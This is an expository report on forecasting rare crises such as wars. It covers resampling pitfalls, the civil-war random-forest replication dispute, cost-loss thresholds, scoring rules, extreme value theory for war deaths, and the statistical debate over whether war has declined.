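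Some studies also overstate the benefit because they resample before splitting the data into training and test sets. Copies of the same event can then end up in both sets, so the model is partly tested on cases it has already seen, which is a form of data leakage. Invented cases cause a similar problem. From a random sample of 300 applications, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37 per cent of SMOTE's users resample the whole data set before splitting it. They also describe a review of research on premature births in which more than 20 studies had near-perfect results that fell sharply once the reviewers split the data first.

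### The dispute over random forests and civil war

The best-known use of rebalancing in conflict research led to a long public argument. In 2016, Muchlinski and colleagues compared a random forest with three established logistic regression models of civil war onset. Onsets made up about 1.6 per cent of their 7,140 country-years, and they undersampled the peaceful years. The forest had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for the other models. They also reported a test on African data from after 2000, in which the forest predicted nine of 20 onsets and the logistic regressions predicted none.

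Two groups of critics independently found errors. In a comment in the same journal, Yu Wang (2018) noted that the area under the published curve (AUC) was visibly larger than 0.91. The curve came from a forest predicting its own training data, and its AUC was 0.97. Wang confirmed the 0.91 figure with cross-validation, in which a model repeatedly learns from most of the data and predicts the rest. But under cross-validation the forest missed many wars that it had caught in the original charts.

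The forest's average predicted probability was 33.6 per cent, about 21 times the true rate. Its forecasts added up to about 2,400 civil wars over all the country-years, but 116 began. Wang did not say why the probabilities were so high, but one would expect this after undersampling.

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018) raised more serious objections in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*. They first created a data set of 2,000 cases in which 90 random columns had no connection with the outcome, so a random forest should do no better than chance. The forest appeared to do better when they undersampled before cross-validation, because that balanced the test cases as well. This apparent improvement disappeared when they undersampled only the training data.

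They then trained a forest on the civil war data up to 1989 and tested it on 1990 to 2000. The area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across levels of recall, was 0.43 on the training data and 0.07 on the later years. They concluded that the forest offered no substantial improvement over logistic regression.

The code for the African test randomly drew 737 probabilities from the forest's predictions for the old data and attached them to the new country-years, so the new data had no influence on the "forecasts". Gill (2019), the journal's editor, writes in *Adventures in Replication* that the journal's staff reran the analysis before publication without spotting the errors.

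In their reply, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, admitted that two charts were wrong. They said that a member of their team had posted the wrong code and data for the African test and then lost parts of the originals. They rebuilt the test from scratch and reported very similar results. They also argued that 1989 was a bad year at which to split the data, because the pattern of civil wars changed abruptly when the Cold War ended. (They acknowledged that another team had split the data in the same year and still found that random forests did well.)

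They replied that logistic regression has so few false alarms only because it never predicts a war. This is true at a threshold of 50 per cent, but a forecaster could lower the threshold. The AUC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on a threshold, and the forest still led on it after Wang's corrections. However, cross-validation that assigns country-years at random can test a model on a country's 1975 after training it on the same country's 1974 and 1976. The test on later years is closer to real forecasting, and the forest did badly in it.

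It is therefore still unclear whether the forest ranks countries better, but its probabilities were definitely far too high. Muchlinski and colleagues did not contest Wang's figure of 33.6 per cent. A government that took the forest's output literally would have expected a new civil war in a third of all countries every year.

### When rebalancing is worth it

Undersampling makes sense when data are expensive to collect. King and Zeng recommended it to conflict researchers for this reason, provided that the researchers correct the results. King and Zeng saw little point in collecting more than about two to five times as many peaceful rows as wars. In their data on pairs of countries, a researcher could keep all 1,042 wars and 5,210 peaceful rows, about 2 per cent of the table, and spend the savings on better measurements. Without a correction, the estimated odds of war from this smaller table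 would be about 58 times too high.

King and Zeng also offered weighting as an alternative to adjusting the intercept. Unlike the class weights described above, their weights make the peaceful rows count for more, so that the share of crises in the weighted sample is again close to the real share.

Rebalancing may also be harmless if the forecaster only needs a ranking, for example to choose the ten countries that most need a visit. Sometimes it improves the ranking. In Andersen and colleagues' largest data set, with 3.7 million blood-sugar readings from intensive care, undersampling raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered its precision-recall score. Intharah and colleagues describe a comparison on 104 data sets in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. Other studies they review suggest that such gains mostly disappear with stronger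 models.

Forecasters who also want probabilities can recalibrate the output. The formula is the simplest way, since it needs only the base rate, and it suits undersampling. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* tested a similar correction in simulations and on data from a stroke trial, and found that it generally improved calibration, which was very poor in the uncorrected models.

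The formula can give badly wrong results after SMOTE, because the synthetic cases change what a typical event looks like as well as the number of events. When Liu applied the formula to boosted trees trained with SMOTE, the average calibration error did not improve. The formula can even make warnings too low. For the model of intensive care deaths in the table above, SMOTE had shifted the log-odds by only about 0.4, so subtracting 3.0, as the formula requires, would leave the odds roughly 14 times too low.

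The alternative is to set aside some data, compare the model's scores with what happened, and fit a curve that converts the scores into probabilities. This cut the error of Liu's SMOTE models from 0.061 to between 0.021 and 0.025, which was lower than the error without any resampling. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations, however, recalibration did not always correct the distortion caused by resampling. Recalibration also leaves fewer events for training. Liu reserved 30 per cent of the training data for it, and the same split of the civil war data would leave about 81 onsets to train the model and 35 to recalibrate it.

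## How do the threshold and the scoring rule decide between misses and false alarms?

A warning system with perfectly calibrated probabilities can still miss every crisis or raise many false alarms, depending on its threshold. The best threshold depends on how much each type of error harms the user, and for a serious crisis it is usually far below the customary 50 per cent. Forecasts of a single number, such as next month's deaths, similarly depend on the score the model is trained to optimise. Some common scores favour a forecast of zero even when the risk is substantial.

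### When an alarm is worth its cost

Meteorologists have used a simple model of this choice since the early twentieth century. Suppose that acting on a warning costs C whether or not the crisis comes, and that acting averts a loss L if it does come. If the probability of the crisis is q, doing nothing costs q × L on average, while acting always costs C. Acting is therefore cheaper when

q > C/L.

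Richardson concludes in *Predictability and economic value* that each user of reliable probabilities should set a threshold equal to their own cost of acting divided by their loss (C/L). If the loss is 50 times the cost, the threshold is 2 per cent. A threshold of 50 per cent is right only if the loss is twice the cost. A ministry that uses 50 per cent when the loss is 50 times the cost will miss nearly every crisis because of its threshold, even though the probabilities are reliable.

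L is the loss that acting averts, not the total loss from the crisis. If mediation prevents only one war in five, L falls to a fifth of the total loss, and the threshold rises from 2 per cent to 10 per cent.

Cost-loss ratios tend to be low in practice. Richardson's examples include 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

The invented example of 150 countries shows how much the ratio matters. Ten countries have a 20 per cent risk of war and the other 140 have a risk of about 2.1 per cent. These are the expected yearly costs of three policies, in multiples of C:

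| Policy | Loss is 4 × C (threshold 25%) | Loss is 20 × C (threshold 5%) | Loss is 50 × C (threshold 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 20 | 100 | 250 |
| Alarms for the ten | 22 | 70 | 160 |
| Alarms for all 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Each column has a different best policy, even though the probabilities are the same. In the last column, the best policy is to act everywhere, although about 145 of the 150 alarms will be false. Few ministries could afford that. If a ministry has money for only ten countries, it should pick the ten at highest risk, regardless of the threshold.

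The same arithmetic applies to Ulfelder's hypothetical model, which flagged 33 countries and caught four of five wars. Acting on its alarms is worthwhile if averting four wars saves more than 33 interventions cost, so L has to be at least about 8 times C. If L is more than 117 times C, acting in all 150 countries is cheaper than acting only in the 33 flagged ones and missing one war.

Forecasts are worth most to users whose cost-loss ratio (C/L) equals the base rate, because without a forecast they have no reason to prefer always acting to never acting. In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of power cuts caused by weather, the value of the forecasts peaks at a C/L of 0.022, close to the base rate.

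Users with very low ratios need a model that can tell small probabilities apart. Weather services estimate probabilities with an ensemble: they run the forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions and count the runs in which the event occurs. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single run predicting unusually warm temperatures one day ahead was useful only at ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, while an ensemble was useful between 0.01 and 0.71.

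*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that even ensembles struggled to provide value for rain and wind at cost-loss ratios under 0.01. Too few runs may be part of the reason, since an ensemble of 50 cannot give a probability between 0 and 2 per cent. Richardson calculated that for an event with a frequency of 1 per cent, ensembles of several hundred runs could help users with low ratios.

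The rule also requires calibrated probabilities, so scores from models trained on rebalanced data need to be corrected first. At a base rate of 1 per cent, a 2 per cent threshold on the uncorrected scores of a model trained on balanced data would set off alarms almost everywhere. The customary 50 per cent threshold on those scores corresponds to a true risk of 1 per cent, which would suit a user whose loss is 100 times the cost. Forecasters who rebalance their data and keep the 50 per cent threshold have therefore chosen a ratio of cost to loss, probably without noticing.

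### Net benefit

Medical researchers use a related measure, net benefit, to check whether a model's alarms do more good than harm at a threshold t:

net benefit = [hits − false alarms × t/(1 − t)] / number of cases.

The cost-loss rule determines the weight on false alarms. A false alarm wastes C, while a hit saves L − C, because the user avoids the loss but still spends C on acting. If L is 50 times C, a hit saves 49 times C, so each false alarm counts 1/49 as much as a hit. The threshold t = C/L = 0.02 gives the same weight, since t/(1 − t) = 0.02/0.98 = 1/49. Similarly, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a 5 per cent threshold treats an untreated disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

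Never raising an alarm has a net benefit of zero. A useful model has to beat both that and an alarm for everyone. For Ulfelder's 33 alarms, the figures before dividing by the 150 countries are:

| Threshold | Ulfelder's model | Alarm for every country |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 − 29/49 = 3.4 | 5 − 145/49 = 2.0 |
| 10% | 4 − 29/9 = 0.8 | 5 − 145/9 = −11.1 |
| 20% | 4 − 29/4 = −3.3 | 5 − 145/4 = −31.3 |

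A government that would act only on a risk of 20 per cent or more should ignore these alarms, but one with a threshold of 2 per cent should act on them.

People can reasonably disagree about the threshold for the same problem. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate on ovarian tumours. A threshold of 10 per cent is common, but clinicians from different countries gave values from 5 to 40 per cent.

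### Why a good model can forecast zero deaths

Some conflict models forecast a number of deaths instead of a probability. Suppose a district has a 97 per cent chance of no deaths next month and a 3 per cent chance of 500. The best single forecast depends on how the forecaster scores it.

- Under squared error, the expected penalty for a forecast a is 0.97 × a² + 0.03 × (500 − a)². This is smallest at the mean, which is 15.
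- Under absolute error, the expected penalty for a forecast between 0 and 500 is 0.97 × a + 0.03 × (500 − a), or 15 + 0.94 × a. This is smallest at zero, the median.
- If only an exact hit counts, the best forecast is the most likely value, which is also zero.
- Under squared error on the logarithm of (1 + deaths), the best forecast is the mean on the log scale, converted back into deaths. The mean is 0.03 × ln 501, or 0.187, and e^0.187 − 1 is about 0.2.

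Forecasters score deaths on a log scale because a few very large wars would otherwise dominate the score. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) shows that if one transforms the outcome and then applies a score suited to the mean, the best forecast is the mean of the transformed values. Converting that mean from the log scale back to deaths does not recover the mean number of deaths.

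The gap stays large at much higher risks:

| Chance of 500 deaths | Mean | Median | Best forecast on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 50 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 150 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 60% | 300 | 500 | 40.7 |

In a hundred districts with a 3 per cent risk, one would expect 1,500 deaths in total. The forecasts made on the log scale would add up to about 20, and the medians to zero. All of these forecasts come from exactly the right probabilities, so a zero in the output does not prove that the model has underestimated the risk. (Some real conflict models do print zero for most places, as a later section describes.)

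The mean gives the right total, but it is too high in 97 districts out of 100 and far too low in the other three. An aid agency deciding how many people to prepare for may not want the mean. If being one clinic place short is 49 times as bad as having one place empty, the best forecast is the 98th percentile, which here is 500.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) recommends telling forecasters in advance which score will apply, or which quantity to report, such as the mean or a particular percentile. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) adds that the score should suit the quantity requested. That is impossible for the most likely value of a continuous quantity, because no score rewards people for reporting it. Dearborn and Frongillo's *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) shows that indirect methods fail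 too.

### Performance measures when events are rare

Researchers often choose a model, and sometimes its threshold, by maximising a summary measure. These measures contain assumptions about how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm, and the users of a warning system may not share those assumptions.

Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. The best threshold for maximising accuracy is therefore a predicted probability of 50 per cent, which forecasts of rare events seldom reach. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

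Many researchers prefer F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × hits / (alarms + events).

Ulfelder's model has an F1 of 8/38, or 0.21. If wars became ten times rarer and the model kept the same recall and false-positive rate, its F1 would fall to about 0.03.

The threshold that maximises F1 also depends on how well the model performs, rather than on how much harm each kind of error does. F1 is twice the number of correct alarms divided by the number of alarms plus the number of actual crises. Flagging one more case with probability p adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. For a calibrated model whose best F1 is 0.2, the threshold is therefore 10 per cent. For a better model that reaches 0.6, it is 30 per cent, even though missing a war does as much harm in both cases.

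The area under the precision-recall curve, which Neunhoeffer and Sternberg used for civil wars, also falls with the base rate, and is about equal to it for a model that ranks cases at random. AUC does not fall with the base rate, so it can be misleading about how many alarms will be false. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, estimates that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a precision of about 70 per cent when half of the people reoffend, but only 10 per cent when 3 per cent do.

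There is good reason to report precision, but not necessarily to choose models by the precision-recall area. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared how AUC and the precision-recall area reward improvements. If a model ranks a peaceful country just above one that goes to war, swapping the two raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more near the top. McDermott and colleagues argue that when misses do much more harm than false alarms, mistakes near the bottom should count for more.

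They also simulated two groups with event rates of 5 and 1 per cent. When they used the precision-recall area to choose among random changes to the ranking, the ranking improved for the 5 per cent group and got worse for the 1 per cent group. The equivalent in a warning system would be a model that gets better at ranking the usual trouble spots and worse at spotting danger in normally peaceful countries. On real data, the pattern appeared where the groups' event rates were far apart, but the results were mixed where the rates were closer.

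Some measures get worse when a forecaster corrects probabilities that are too low. In Van Calster and colleagues' data on ovarian tumours, there were 23 per cent more cancers than the model predicted. When they recalibrated the model, accuracy and F1 at the 10 per cent threshold fell, but the Brier score and the other strictly proper measures improved. A measure is strictly proper if only the correct probabilities give the best score on average.

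Proper measures also contain assumptions about costs. The Brier score in effect averages a forecast's performance over users whose C/L is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so ratios below 0.05 get only a twentieth of the weight. In Richardson's example, heavy rain occurred in about 2 per cent of cases. The forecasts scored only 0.06 by the Brier measure, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than knowing the base rate. Yet users with the C/L best suited to the forecasts got about 60 per cent of the value of a perfect forecast.

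Log loss, another proper score, gives more weight to extreme ratios. Flores and colleagues propose versions of both scores that average only over the ratios a user considers plausible. (The next section covers scores that put extra weight on extreme outcomes.)

### A proposal for very rare events

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, proposes measures whose best thresholds stay away from 0 and 1 however rare the event becomes. The main one is

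M = recall / [α × false-positive rate + (1 − α)],

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. A higher α penalises false alarms more heavily. (The paper's text claims that lower values give fewer alarms, but its own results show the threshold rising with α.)

Nikolopoulos simulated events with base rates from one in 100 to one in a million. With a moderately good model, the threshold that maximised F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99, while the average threshold for M was between 0.29 and 0.39, depending on α. A second test used 45,000 borrowers, 6.64 per cent of whom had defaulted. As Nikolopoulos removed defaulters, lowering the default rate to 0.1 per cent, the best threshold for F1 varied between 0.16 and 0.71, while the average thresholds for M were 0.01 to 0.04.

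The thresholds for M stay the same because its formula leaves out the base rate, but this omission is also the formula's main weakness. With a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 20 per cent, M is the same whether war breaks out in one case in 30 or one in 30,000. At the first rate there are about seven false alarms for every hit, and at the second about 7,500. Ignoring this difference makes sense only if a miss becomes more harmful in proportion to the event's rarity. Nikolopoulos makes this assumption openly and argues that it fits bank supervision and safety engineering. It seems doubtful for wars, since a war in a region where wars are ten times rarer does not usually do ten times the damage.

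The design of the tests also causes part of the problem that M is meant to solve. Nikolopoulos kept the models' scores fixed while making the events rarer, so the scores were no longer calibrated. Once only 0.1 per cent of borrowers defaulted, a forecast of 10 per cent meant a real risk of about 0.16 per cent. Raising the threshold on those scores makes sense. If the forecaster recalibrated them instead, the cost-loss threshold would stay at C/L at any base rate.

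M also produces an odd threshold in the paper's own example, where a miss costs a lender 20 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold is about 1 per cent, whereas the cost-loss rule gives about 5 per cent. Nor are M's thresholds always steadier than F1's relative to their average. With α at 0.10, the standard deviation was 52 per cent of the average for M and 34 per cent for F1, although M's thresholds varied much less in absolute terms. Van Calster and colleagues object more generally to choosing a threshold by maximising a statistic, because the consequences of the decision should determine the threshold. Nikolopoulos does not intend M to replace proper scores, and recommends using those to develop and calibrate the model.

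### Alarm budgets

Organisations that cannot quantify the harm from a missed crisis may still know how many false alarms they can tolerate. They can then choose the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within that limit. But they have to set the threshold using past data, and the number of false alarms may change afterwards.

Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, tested this on 350 American shares from 2004 to 2011. The event was not a crash but the moment when a standard statistical test begins to flag a share's price as accelerating explosively. Fewer than 1 per cent of the rows were followed by such a moment within ten trading days. Singh set thresholds on one period for budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 false alarms per share per year, then applied them unchanged to later data. Boosted trees gave these results for warnings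 up to ten trading days ahead:

| Budget | Recall, balanced training | Actual false alarms | Recall, full training data | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.5% | 0.61 | 15.3% | 1.16 |
| 1 | 24.1% | 1.03 | 25.1% | 1.51 |
| 2 | 42.5% | 1.64 | 40.5% | 1.84 |

Even when the most false alarms were allowed, the models missed more than half of the episodes. The model with balanced training stayed fairly close to its false-alarm targets, but the one trained on all the data gave more than twice as many false alarms as planned when the fewest were allowed. Singh attributes the gaps between planned and actual false alarms to differences between the scores in the two periods.

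The false-alarm budgets are looser than they sound. One false alarm per share per year allows 350 a year across the whole set. Singh's event rates imply that each share had an episode about once every five or six years, so the balanced model gave roughly 20 to 30 false alarms for every episode it caught.

These averages come from only five test periods. In one of them, the model with full training data had an AUC of 0.137, which means it ranked the shares almost backwards. Changing the threshold cannot fix such a ranking, because lowering it mostly adds false alarms before it catches the real events.

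An organisation could keep its workload constant by flagging a fixed number of cases each month instead of using a fixed threshold. The system would then raise as many alarms in a quiet month as in a dangerous one, and if more crises were about to begin than it could flag, it would miss some even with a perfect ranking.

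## Can a probability of one in a hundred or less be estimated and checked?

Forecasters can estimate a probability of one in a hundred or less, but if the event has hardly ever happened, the estimate depends more on their assumptions than on the data. Checking the estimate takes many similar forecasts, about 1,000 to tell a risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent. A model's estimate can therefore be double or half the true risk for years before anyone can show the error.

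### A record with no events

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so the observed rate for the eighty years from 1946 to 2025 is zero. Few people would conclude that there is no risk. A forecaster has to combine this record with other evidence or assumptions to get a more sensible estimate.

Bayesian statisticians add a prior, which describes how plausible each level of risk seemed before the data came in. The most convenient priors for a yearly risk work like imaginary extra years: *a* years in which the event happened and *b* years in which it did not. After *n* real years without the event, the estimated risk for the next year is

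a / (a + b + n).

Laplace's rule sets both *a* and *b* to 1, which treats every risk from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible in advance. Jeffreys' prior sets both to one half, which favours risks close to 0 or 100 per cent. (Firth's method, described earlier, also adds half an event and half a non-event in simple cases.) These are the results after eighty quiet years, with three other priors for comparison:

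| Prior | a | b | Estimated yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Laplace | 1 | 1 | 1.2% |
| Initial guess of 10% | 1 | 9 | 1.1% |
| Initial guess of 1%, loosely held | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| Initial guess of 1%, firmly held | 1 | 99 | 0.6% |

Except in the last row, the estimate is roughly *a* divided by eighty, where the eighty comes from the data and *a* comes entirely from the prior.

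A record of eighty quiet years fits a wide range of yearly risks, so it cannot show which prior is right. The chance of such a record is 92 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, and 45 per cent if the risk is 1 per cent, so the evidence favours the lower risk by only about two to one. At a risk of 3.7 per cent, the chance falls to 5 per cent, which makes 3.7 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. This bound requires no prior, but it only limits how high the risk could plausibly be.

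All these figures assume that the risk is the same every year, that the years are independent, and that only the count matters. The risk was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in a calm year, and the count ignores close calls such as nuclear false alarms, which a later section describes. A constant risk also means that a long quiet period does not make the next year any safer, which may be wrong for war in general. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) found that the gaps between interstate conflicts over the past two centuries follow a power law, in which very long gaps are unusually common. With such gaps, the risk of a new conflict falls the longer peace lasts.

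The estimate also depends on how the forecaster frames the question. Starting in 1946 leaves out 1945, the only year in which anyone used nuclear weapons in war. With 1945 included, the observed rate is one year in 81, and Laplace's rule gives 2.4 per cent instead of 1.2. If the forecaster instead applies the rule separately to ten regions, each with eighty quiet years, the ten risks add up to about 12 per cent. These differences are far larger than the bias King and Zeng warned about.

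### Extrapolating from smaller events

Forecasters who have no examples of an enormous disaster often have many examples of smaller ones, but ordinary machine learning is poorly suited to extrapolating from them. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that flexible models such as neural networks predict well where they have plenty of data. Beyond that range, they explain, the predictions are arbitrary because the models are built on almost no assumptions about how the data arose.

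Extreme value theory supplies an assumption. The forecaster picks a high threshold *u*, discards everything below it, and studies how far the remaining cases (the exceedances) lie above it. For most well-known distributions, if the threshold is high enough, the exceedances approximately follow a single family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ [1 + γ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/γ).

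The scale parameter σ stretches or compresses the curve. The shape parameter γ determines how quickly the largest events become rare:

- If γ is below 0, there is a maximum possible size.
- If γ is 0, the probability falls exponentially.
- If γ is above 0, the tail is heavy, which means that the probability falls much more slowly.
- If γ is 1 or more, the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite.

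A high threshold leaves few cases, but a low one includes cases that do not follow the curve.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) applied this method to 565 wars and mass killings from the past 2,000 years. Cirillo and Taleb set the threshold at 25,000 deaths, which 331 of the conflicts exceeded, and estimated a shape parameter of 1.5 and a scale of about 90,600. For a conflict that has passed the threshold, the next table compares the implications of their curve with those of a curve that has the same scale but a shape of 0.

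| Deaths | Chance with shape 1.5 | Chance with shape 0 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 15% | 0.002% |
| More than 10 million | 3.3% | practically 0 |
| More than 100 million | 0.7% | practically 0 |

With the heavy tail, conflicts ten times as large are only four to five times as rare.

One reason for this may be the way wars escalate. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines yearly battle deaths in about 320 conflicts between 1946 and 2008. From one year to the next, a tenfold rise in deaths was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Because these changes multiply, wars that start equally small can end up vastly different in size. Very large civil wars tended to die down, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation.

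When a quantity has a heavy tail, a short record usually understates its mean. Suppose that 99 crises in 100 kill 1,000 people each and the hundredth kills a million, so that the mean is about 11,000. A record of 20 crises has an 82 per cent chance of including none that killed a million, in which case its average is 1,000. The other 18 per cent of records have an average of about 51,000 or more. As with the very small samples described earlier, the average over all possible records equals the true mean, but any single record is probably too low. For forecasts based on past averages, at least, this supports the fourth claim in the first section, that forecasts understate the size of a crisis.

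Cirillo and Taleb estimated the size of this error for war deaths. A shape parameter of 1.5 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. They therefore used a transformation that caps deaths at the world's population, and called the resulting average the "shadow mean". They also scaled past death tolls to the population of 2015. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths on this scale, the recorded average was 17.7 million and the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice as high. With a cut-off of 50,000, the shadow mean was nearly three times the recorded average.

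The shadow mean is very uncertain because, according to the fitted curve, more than half of it comes from conflicts that would kill over 19 per cent of humanity, a larger share than any recorded conflict has killed. The finding that the tail is heavy is more reliable. Death toll estimates for the same war can differ widely (from 8 to 36 million for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China), but varying the tolls within such ranges hardly changed the shape parameter. It also stayed above 1 in more than 99 per cent of 100,000 trials in which Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold.

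### The dispute over the decline of war

The estimated risk of a very large war also depends on which period the estimate uses. There has been no world war since 1945, and the historian John Gaddis called the following decades the "Long Peace". A rate based on the past two centuries is too high if the world has become more peaceful, while a rate based only on the decades since 1945 is too low if the world has just been lucky.

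Cirillo and Taleb think luck is enough to explain sixty years without a conflict that killed at least 5 million people. In their data, such conflicts began about 93 years apart on average. At a constant rate, the chance of a sixty-year gap is about 52 per cent. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) adds that the risk of violent conflict has not been falling, and that people underestimate it when they rely on year-to-year changes in the average.

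Clauset (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, using 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. He defined large wars as those in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. One occurred every 6.2 years on average up to 1939 and every 12.8 years afterwards. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Clauset kept the dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly gave each a size drawn at random from the whole record. In 62 per cent of these simulated histories, some stretch of 64 years had as few large wars as 1940 to 2003. He calculated that the postwar pattern would have to last about another hundred years to become statistically significant.

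Under the same unchanging model, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in the next hundred years is 43 per cent. The model adds little here, because one such war in 181 years already implies about 42 per cent. Clauset gives a margin of error of one percentage point, which is too small to cover the uncertainty about how fast the largest wars become rare. He estimated the exponent that controls this as 1.53 plus or minus 0.07. A simple calculation with his fitted curve gives 37 per cent at the central value, and from 23 to 55 per cent across the exponent's margin of error.

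Other researchers do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same collection of 95 wars but modelled the sizes of all of them, not only the largest. They concluded that the distribution of sizes had probably changed, most likely in 1950. The date is uncertain. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) reports that Hjort had earlier arrived at 1965. *Pi-Change* (2026), which also includes civil and colonial wars, finds breaks in 1913 and 1946, but its method assumed from the start that changes around 1914 and 1939 were likely. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) also uses how often the phrase "anti-war" appears in print, and has to assume that attitudes and battle deaths changed at the same time.

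Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel argue in *After the Hemoclysm* that the standard list of wars between states is biased. It leaves out most nineteenth-century wars involving a side that Britain and France did not recognise as a state, so it contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. This makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. They used a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. At the rate before 1951, one would expect about 82 wars in the following 61 years, but only 49 began. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars would have been below 0.01 per cent.

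At the earlier rate, 40 wars above the median size (about 4,200 soldiers killed) would have been expected, but there were 28. The probability of so few was just over 3 per cent. Both tests treat the earlier rate as exactly known. Allowing for chance in both periods raises the second probability to about 6 per cent, while the first stays below 0.1 per cent. There is no sign of a decline in wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed. Ten began in the 151 years to 1950 and four in the next 61, or about one every 15 years in both periods.

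The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems. There is good evidence that conventional wars became less frequent after 1950, but not that the largest ones did. The largest wars are so rare that a real decline could go undetected. Spagat and colleagues calculated that even for wars above the median size, their test had less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent decline.

People who believe the risk of a great war has fallen mostly rely on other evidence. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an essay by Taleb, Pinker cites the near disappearance of territorial conquest, shorter military service and lower military spending relative to national income. He also points out that war can become less likely while the worst possible war becomes more destructive. A forecaster who accepts this has to estimate the probability of war and its potential destructiveness separately.

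### How many forecasts a check needs

Suppose that a model gives many countries a 1 per cent risk of war and the true risk is 2 per cent. To detect the error, one counts the wars that follow and asks whether there are too many for a 1 per cent risk. By the usual conventions, the test should wrongly reject a correct forecast at most 5 per cent of the time and detect the error 80 per cent of the time. If p is the forecast and r the true risk, the number of independent forecasts it needs is about

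[1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(r(1 − r))]² / (r − p)².

| Forecast | True risk | Forecasts needed | Events if the forecast is right | Events at the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 86 | 9 | 17 |
| 1% | 2% | 980 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,900 | 10 | 20 |

Each tenfold drop in the risk requires roughly ten times as many forecasts, because the test always needs about the same number of events.

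Yearly forecasts of 1 per cent for each of 150 countries would add up to a thousand forecasts in less than seven years. But wars spread across borders and a country's risk changes slowly, so the forecasts are not really independent and the check would take longer. For an event that concerns the whole world, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, there would be only one forecast a year, and collecting a thousand would take a thousand years.

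### Brier and logarithmic scores

Forecasters usually compare models by a score, and the choice of score matters a lot when probabilities are small. The Brier score, described earlier, averages the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The logarithmic score (log loss) averages −ln(q), where q is the forecast probability of the outcome that occurred. Both scores are strictly proper, and lower is better.

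If the true risk is 1 per cent, wrong forecasts worsen the expected scores by these amounts:

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% worse | infinitely worse |
| 0.1% | 0.8% worse | 25% worse |
| 0.5% | 0.3% worse | 3.5% worse |
| 2% | 1.0% worse | 5.6% worse |
| 5% | 16% worse | 44% worse |

The Brier score changes little with most of these errors because the expected penalty for an error is the squared gap between the forecast and the true risk, which is tiny when the gap is small. A forecast of zero gets the same expected penalty as a forecast of twice the true risk. The logarithmic score depends on ratios. When the event happens, the penalty is 4.6 points for a forecast of 1 per cent, 6.9 for 0.1 per cent, and infinite for zero.

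This matters when a model learns by minimising the score. Under the Brier score, forecasting zero for 100 countries that each have a 1 per cent risk of war adds as much to the expected total as forecasting 40 per cent for one country whose risk is 50 per cent. Yet one of those 100 countries will, on average, go to war. A model with limited flexibility may therefore lose accuracy at low probabilities in exchange for a small gain at middling ones.

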